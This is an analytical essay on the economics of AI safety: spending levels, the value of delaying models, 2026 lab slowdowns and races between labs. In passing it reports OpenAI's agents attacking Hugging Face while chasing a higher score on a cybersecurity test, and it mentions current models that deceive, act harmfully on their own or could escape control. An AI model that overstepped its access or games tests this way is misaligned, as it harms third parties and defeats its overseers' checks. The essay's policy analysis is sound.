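Growiec and Prettner connect the 10 percent figure with Yann LeCun, one of the least worried AI experts. But LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent, whereas the calculation behind the figure uses about 2 percent because it assumes that the takeover has already happened. The figure is also the most that a complete solution would be worth, and nobody can offer one. Jones estimates how much to spend on partial solutions with diminishing returns.

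They also calculate the largest risk people should accept in exchange for the growth, which is 0.28 percent under what they consider realistic risk aversion. This result is very sensitive to the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, and so already have 99.5 percent of the satisfaction that any amount of growth could bring. If people consumed only 47 times that level, the same formula would give a limit of about 9 percent. Jones's model is less sensitive to this assumption because he uses the $10 million value of life to set the scale.

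### The case for accepting more risk

AI might also save lives. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth, and found that the acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also cures diseases. Extra income matters less and less to people who are already rich, but a longer life gives them more years to enjoy their income. If AI doubled lifespans, even fairly risk-averse people might accept a double-digit chance of extinction. A person with 40 years left who was offered 80 would gain years on average at any risk below 50 percent, though discounting and risk aversion lower that limit.

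This assumes that people cannot get the same benefits more safely. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Allowing for medical progress without advanced AI would presumably weaken it further. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could design pathogens as well as vaccines, and that the other extinction risks it might reduce are tiny compared with the one it creates. That is a good answer for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, but it doesn't address Jones's point about individuals, nearly all of whom will otherwise die within a century.

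The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, so a six-week delay in the arrival of cures would cost some 7 million lives. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

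(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97 percent.

That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, Bostrom's equations imply that developers should wait until it falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22, and developers should launch when the risk is about 10 percent. Starting from 20 percent, they would wait a little over three years.

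Discounting future years lengthens the wait, as does valuing each extra year a little less than the one before. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so developers often do best to finish it quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

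One of the inputs, an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, overstates how many people would die during a delay. It is based on people having an average of 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, developers in the example would wait until the risk fell to 3 or 4 percent, which would more than double the delay.

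The more basic dispute is over whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to that restriction and doubts that ordinary people would gamble everyone's life for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. This need for consent seems the strongest of the objections, because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to choosing risky surgery, and a surgical patient risks only their own life.

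Jones's spending estimates also ignore future generations, yet they support very large sacrifices. The two positions are compatible because Jones considers giving up money, while Bostrom considers waiting longer for superintelligence. If superintelligence could give everyone centuries of life, that would be a reason to spend more on safety research, since faster research would make the launch safer and shorten the wait.

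### Inputs that nobody has measured

Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of doom ranging from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In Jones's baseline, the lowest estimate implies spending nothing and the highest implies spending about 60 percent of GDP. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says the experts' answers may reflect overconfidence, vivid examples or the wording of the questions. Lashkari also suggests that people who distrust all the estimates could choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. That rule favours caution, but people would still have to agree on which probabilities are plausible.

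The effectiveness of spending is even harder to estimate, because there is hardly any evidence about it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Jones's baseline would have the United States alone spend roughly $4.6 trillion a year, some 90,000 times as much. Nobody knows whether there are enough capable researchers to use the first trillion, or how much a second trillion would reduce the risk. Because of this uncertainty, even if everyone agreed that the risk was 1 percent, the best budget could be anything from zero to a sixth of GDP.

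### When the loss swamps the sum

Counting future people can make the stakes so large that the other inputs hardly matter. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 claim by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At $10 million a life, that would justify spending many times the world's yearly output on a change too small to detect. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use this kind of reasoning because it "overshoots", requiring extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

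The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in 2009, while working on climate change. If the probability of a loss only halves each time its size doubles, each doubling adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. Weitzman showed in his "dismal theorem" that something similar can happen when the probability of very bad outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, and the harm to welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, society should give up almost everything for a little protection.

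Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If ruin were infinitely bad, people would pay almost anything to avoid a minuscule chance of it, but they accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Capping the loss makes the total finite, but that total depends heavily on the cap.

In Jones's model, the value of the lives of people now living limits how much is worth spending, and so do diminishing returns. Multiplying the baseline value of life by a hundred raises the best spending only to about 60 percent of GDP, because that much spending already removes most of the removable risk. That budget is still absurd, which is a reason not to trust the model far from its baseline.

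### Why a lab cannot read its budget off these figures

Even the 1.8 percent lower bound, at $520 billion a year, is more than seven times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The estimate is for what a whole country should spend, through its governments, universities and companies. Jones does not say how much each should pay, though he notes that the labs' actions have "clearly huge externalities".

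A lab could instead start from a single decision, such as whether to accept a delay that costs $2 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The delay would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 1.7 million, leaving aside any cures it postponed. A small reduction in risk can therefore justify a large sacrifice, but the calculation doesn't establish whether a particular delay would achieve one, and no test could distinguish a reduction of that size from zero.

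To calculate a safety budget, a lab would need to know how much its own models add to the total risk, how far each safeguard would lower that risk, and how rivals would respond. It would also need to count what customers lose. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development itself, so even for society as a whole, safety spending is hard to separate from a decision to develop AI more slowly.

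Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and heads of labs, who seem exceptionally willing to accept existential risk, will be the ones deciding whether to take the gamble. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would spread the cost across the industry, so the most careful lab would not have to bear it alone.

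## What a delay costs and what it buys

A lab can also delay its work for safety. How much the lab loses, and how much danger the delay removes, depend on what it holds back. It might keep a finished model from customers or from its own staff, put off training the next one, or stop the research that would make later models more capable.

### Four things a lab can hold back

When a lab delays a release, its staff can keep using the model, even to build its successor, so the lab loses sales but little ground in research. This kind of delay mainly protects people whom customers might use the model to harm, so it makes sense when the filters against misuse are too weak.

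Delaying internal use has roughly the opposite effect. Staff keep using an older model while testers look for faults in the new one, before it gets broad access to the company's network. The delay also slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

If the lab delays a training run, the next model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can misuse or steal it. But researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the run uses all of them once it starts. This creates an "overhang" of progress that builds up during the delay and then arrives at once. To avoid it, the lab would have to stop capability research as well. This kind of delay sets the lab back the most, because a rival that kept going would gain on it every week.

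annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule for internal use. A lab would file a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults of more capable models take longer to show. The lab could go on training the model throughout. annawang decided against blocking training too, because that would create an overhang and give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

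### Danger from having a model and danger from improving it

Gan uses a distinction that Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, so it accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways nobody expects, and it accumulates with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The total hazard per month is

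λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and the pace is how much capability the lab gains per month. S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

If a lab takes twelve months instead of six to reach the next level of capability and learns nothing about safety on the way, the state hazard doubles, because the lab spends twice as long with models that are already somewhat dangerous. The step hazard stays the same, since the lab still takes the same step. In Gan's main scenario, a rule that held capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would lengthen development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

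One odd exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, while models are still fairly harmless. It would lower the probability by 4.7 points even if safety research were useless. The lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later moves quickly through the capability levels where each month is most dangerous. This result assumes that a fast increase in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. People who worry about overhangs think fast increases are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that the catch-up could add risk if they are right.

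Otherwise, a delay helps only if researchers learn more about safety while the lab waits. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing deception or harmful autonomous behavior. Current models do misbehave in these ways, which gives researchers something to study.

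### The value of a month

The value of a month is the reduction in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay buys. For a lab that stops advancing for a month and then carries on as it would have done, Gan's formula is approximately

v = mA − w.

A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the safety knowledge the lab gains in the month, and w is the state hazard of standing still that month. If the hazard ahead is 0.10, a month of research removes about 5 percent of it, and the current model carries a hazard of 0.002 a month, the delay is worth 0.005 − 0.002, or 0.003. If the safety team did no research that month, the delay would be worth −0.002.

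Gan's scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance that humans lose control at full speed, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge, which removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. The first month of delay is therefore worth

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117,

enough to lower the 75 percent to about 72.

Later months of delay are worth less, and after about month 16 further delay does harm, because by then the existing model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value of a delay also depends on how the lab uses its chips. If it moves the compute from capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the first month is worth 0.255. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed.

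Waiting for better models to study could be wiser than pausing at once. Gan tests a case where safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what a lab learns at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the first day to month 9. The later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points and the immediate one by 44.8. A lab would therefore lose fairly little by pausing too early, but it could lose much more by pausing too late.

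### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic used three of the four kinds of delay. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

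The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pause has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers improve. Some news coverage confused it with the training delay, though the two address different dangers. Better classifiers stop customers from misusing an existing model, while the training delay gives staff time to secure the weights of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

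Anthropic earlier slowed its own use of a frontier model by limiting staff access while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it is now trying a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model internally for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend the period substantially.

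Anthropic did not stop capability research, but it took people away from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. In Gan's terms this raises m, the amount the lab learns in a month, and without it the six weeks would be worth much less. (Whether the delay cost Anthropic any money is unclear, and its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement.)

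OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says OpenAI's slowdown was about as long as Anthropic's. OpenAI was responding to an accident, whereas Anthropic describes its delay as proactive. The contrast is only partial, because Anthropic had also had milder incidents, and Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

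That incident was one of two developments that persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

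### How much time these measures gain

In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying a training run by six weeks delays dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and getting more out of existing models, so the delayed run will start with a better training recipe.

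A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Lifland estimates how long it would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
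|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures differ mostly because they measure the delay to different milestones. When a lab has to do research with an older model, its next model arrives late, which delays the start of the one after that. A day of waiting therefore postpones automated research by roughly a day and superintelligence by more than two days. That the estimates are consistent with each other is only weak support for them, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI takeoff. Lifland also assumes that the lab keeps to the waiting period throughout the takeoff, while Anthropic calls its version an experiment.

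Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and each 14-day wait halts all progress, the waits gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström intends these assumptions to be generous. In Gould and Bostock's calculation the same wait gains only 37 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

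These delays are all much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two, and they also look short compared with the time that may be left. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down substantially. A lab that expected this would have perhaps a year left, and the 14-day wait would add two weeks to it.

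But the estimates show only how late a capability would arrive, not how much safer it would be by then. At the start of Gan's scenario, two or three days of ordinary safety research would lower the 75 percent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Moving staff could easily matter more than the delay. If the transfers made safety research 10 percent faster for 18 months, Anthropic would learn as much as it would from 1.8 months of delay, though more gradually. That is about twenty times what it would learn in two or three days. Better security is also worth having before there is a new model to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

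Critics of the 14-day wait disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and that Anthropic should stop on its own. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If talks failed, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland also prefers limits on the compute labs use for research. Johnson reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives labs a reason to build safer technology. Amodei is right about the incentive, but it works only if someone can tell when the safeguards are good enough, which a limit on compute doesn't require.

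### Promising low risk and a short delay

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed some limit, and that the country's labs will never fall so far behind schedule that a foreign rival overtakes them. Gan calls these promises a risk ceiling and a development deadline, and works out when a regulator can keep both.

In the scenario, total hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three frontier companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it may take at most 30 months.

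Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore has to halve the hazard

log₂(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 5.8 times.

Gan sets a standard level of productivity for safety research. At that level, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total. Less productive research would take proportionally longer. If productivity were below 57 percent of the standard (17.2/30), the work would take more than 30 months, and the lab could not keep both promises on any schedule.

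A lab that spent all 30 months on safety would never build the final model, so in practice it needs research to be more productive than that. Gan proposes that the lab spend all its compute on safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path exactly a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the lab would then have four times as much. It could repeat the old path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the standard. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

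Under this plan, customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had. In return, the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, if research is as productive as the standard in both cases. If research is only 69 percent as productive, the probability under the plan is 8 percent.

The 13 percent looks small because services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes after month 30. Customers still lose all of the value from the first two years, and the lab might find the delay harder to survive than they would. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so ten quarters without customers would require about $100 billion from investors or a government, even if its spending stopped growing.

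Better evidence would greatly reduce the value lost by making the promises. A regulator who knew that productivity was at least standard could let the lab learn for only 7.5 months. After that, 21 percent of compute would go to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard can still allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would reach 77 percent. The risk under Gan's plan is far lower because the hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. Without a deadline, a ceiling could also cause long delays. If safety research were half as productive as the standard, a lab that slowed down just enough to obey the ceiling would run 25 months late, and at a quarter of the standard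 it would run 52 months late. A regulator could avoid such delays by fixing how labs divide their compute, which would make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain.

### Which inputs are judgements

Hazard, productivity and time are related by arithmetic, but most of the numbers used are opinions. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent risk, the 18 months, the number of companies and the 12-month allowance for delay. It also judged that a strict system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to fall that far. The standard productivity is therefore a forecaster's judgement converted into a monthly rate. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as how fast compute grows and how much labs learn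 about safety without dedicated compute.

Gan repeats the calculation with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the limits stay at 57 and 69 percent. They would change if the regulator kept the same ceiling. In that case, if the final model were a tenth as dangerous, the lab would need about 2.5 halvings instead of 5.8.

A shakier assumption is that what a lab learns from today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models became more capable, Gan's plan would fail even at standard productivity. Anthropic's six weeks of alignment work depend on the same assumption on a smaller scale, where the company can test it by checking whether methods that worked on one Claude model still work on the next.

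## How competition changes what one lab will give up

A lab that holds back a model while its rivals carry on loses customers and part of its lead, and someone else may soon release an equally dangerous model. Many people who want AI development to slow down therefore oppose having one lab slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

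### The case against slowing alone

If the most careful of three labs paused for a year, its rivals would keep training models and pick up its customers, whose money would buy them more chips. Most of the danger comes from the labs with the weakest safeguards, so the pause would remove the safest models and leave the riskiest. When the careful lab returned, it would have less money for safety research, no frontier model to study, and less influence over the standards that governments and other companies set. A report summarised by Fudan University reaches much the same conclusion, and so proposes a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stop together, with effective verification.

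Each step of this argument is open to question. A careful lab's own models can escape control or help someone carry out a poisoning, so stopping removes some danger whatever its rivals do. The rivals may also slow down, since they would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that Chinese companies are about four to eight months behind American ones but would need roughly a year to catch up if the Americans halted, because much of their progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American discoveries. As for influence, a lead helps safety only if the lab eventually uses it to slow down or to persuade others to.

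Every lab can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them slows. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed. Whether labs are in this situation depends on how dangerous the race is and how much each lab can see of what the others are doing.

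### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

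Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en),

with complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

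If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. If one lab left a three-team race, the risk would fall from 67 to 50 percent because the remaining two would cut fewer corners. Halving the enmity would eliminate the risk in a two-team race.

More information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to go faster, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

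The model leaves out much of what labs argue about. Each team chooses only once, so it can't offer to slow down if the others do. The model also assumes that only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster.

### Cheap compute and small advantages

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let labs buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = BX_p^β and s = AX_s^α p^(−θ).

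X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and s is the odds that a lab does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The safety tax here is the elasticity θ, so raising performance by 1 percent lowers s by about θ percent. It measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe, not how much capability a model loses in safety training.

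If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises the odds of safety by 41 percent when θ is 0, leaves them unchanged when θ is 1, and lowers them by 29 percent when θ is 2. When identical labs compete, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to say whether θ is above α/β in practice.

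The paper's results on subsidies bear on whether a careful lab should protect its lead. If one lab gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can afford to be very safe. A small subsidy can do harm, because the favoured lab still has to race and its rivals may cut corners to keep up. Helping a lab that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often makes a disaster more likely. If a lead works like a subsidy, the case for staying ahead is strong for a lab that is far in front and doubtful for one that is a few months in front, which is the most that American labs usually manage. (Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of inputs and did not prove them in general.)

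### When restraint can hold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race between two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

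Suppose the two firms are equally capable and at the limit of what safety allows. They can pace, with both moving at speed g and staying safe, or they can race. Racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but creates a hazard, which the paper summarises in one number, λ. If λ is smaller than that extra growth, each firm prefers a race even to mutual restraint. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own extra growth and still suffers from the rival's. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow even if its rival never does.

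With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, between 0.5 and 1 both racing and pacing are stable, and above 1 racing forever is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ at 0.9. A leader that slows against a rival that races regardless gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing. Two level firms that pace together get 0.4 each, 16 percent more than they would get from racing.

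In that middle range, whether rivals will slow down depends partly on what they expect the careful lab to do. A lab that says it will never slow down first gives them a reason to race. The AI Futures Project suggests that once labs trust each other's risk assessments, they could slow down gradually, as players sometimes come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though a single defector could set everyone racing again.

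Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's models only when they reach the public, after a lag L. A firm that starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and keeps that lead if the rival then races too. Pacing survives any lag if the danger is very high, and fails even with no lag if the danger is very low. At levels of danger in between, pacing generally lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR's, could shorten the lag.

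Information about rivals serves a different purpose here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it was dangerous, which explains the apparent contradiction. Teams in their model have no way to bargain, so learning that a rival is close behind can provoke them to take more risks. In the newer model, labs can bargain, and learning that a rival is keeping its side helps the bargain last. Labs that can respond to each other over months are closer to the newer model. Its main weakness is that it assumes internal AI systems do no harm until release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

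### Three labs racing, and one that stops

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race with a model in which three labs choose what share of compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and the winner of the commercial contest gets a prize. The model uses the scenario from Gan's work on delay, in which the takeoff to AI that surpasses top human experts lasts 18 months at full speed.

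A lab will accept one more month of delay if the value of a month, the cumulative hazard it saves, exceeds some hurdle. If one rule binds all the labs, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate r, because slowing together leaves everyone's chance of the prize unchanged. A lab in a race has a hurdle of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. The discount rate, r, is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule.

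| Situation | Compute for capability research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Two labs racing | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Four or five labs racing | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs, with no advantage from arriving first | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

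The common rule lowers the probability by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest, while each lab still ignores the hazard to the others, accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. But the contest's share depends on which change comes first. If each lab first counts all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

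These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan chose κ to make the labs spend half their compute on research, as the scenario assumes. Whatever the other forces didn't explain was therefore attributed to the contest. No value of κ makes the labs spend half if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent. The calculation also understates the downsides of the 69 months, because it leaves out sales to customers along the way and any foreign lab that might overtake all three.

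If one lab drops to the 0.06 percent share on its own, its rivals slow only from 50 percent to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. Most of it comes from the lab's own models, because each lab accounts for a third of the hazard. Even if the rivals did not slow at all, the probability would fall to about 61 percent.

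Assuming that labs contribute equally to the hazard favours restraint. If the careful lab accounted for only a tenth of the hazard and its rivals did not respond, stopping completely would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 71. That is a much smaller reduction than under an equal split, but very few safeguards could remove 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk. So if most of the danger comes from other labs, stopping alone does less good, but the benefit is not negligible. The rivals' response is less dependable than this direct effect. For small amounts of restraint, they slow down if the prize is more than three times the rest of a lab's value and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value.

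The objection about falling behind is much stronger against a long stop than a short one. By Gan's formula, the lab that drops to 0.06 percent reduces its chance of the prize from one in three to about 1 percent. A lab that finished only six weeks after its rivals would still have a 31 percent chance. Slowing down slightly leaves a racing lab almost no worse off, because it has already sped up to the point where better odds of the prize only just make up for the added danger to itself. The other labs also benefit from its delay. A lab can thus offer small delays with little loss to itself, but it would need the others to join before it could accept a long one.

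### What customers will pay for

Competition for customers can also push a lab towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. An accident damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine, so the agency will pay more for a safer model or train the model further itself. If it does its own training, the amount of safety data it wants in total is

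(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where b is the accident cost that more data could remove, A is how strongly costs affect its profits, λ is the price of data, and β now measures how quickly accidents decline as data grows. If β is 1, making accidents four times as costly doubles the data.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, since each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains over fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to customers. Having more customers reduces this problem, since one improvement to the model serves them all. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a very strict one could make the model unprofitable to offer.

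Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have much less reason to pay to prevent. A travel agency loses business when its own chatbot misbehaves, but if a stranger uses the same model to start an epidemic, the agency suffers no more than a competitor that bought from another lab. Customers will never notice a filter against biological weapons working, so they have little reason to pay for one. They would probably pay for agents that stay within their instructions, though, and that also makes loss of control less likely.

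### Slowing together

The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories include Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed, including that the statement was naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Gan's results partly support the last complaint, since one lab's restraint does reduce the danger, but almost three-quarters of the possible reduction requires the other labs to show restraint too.

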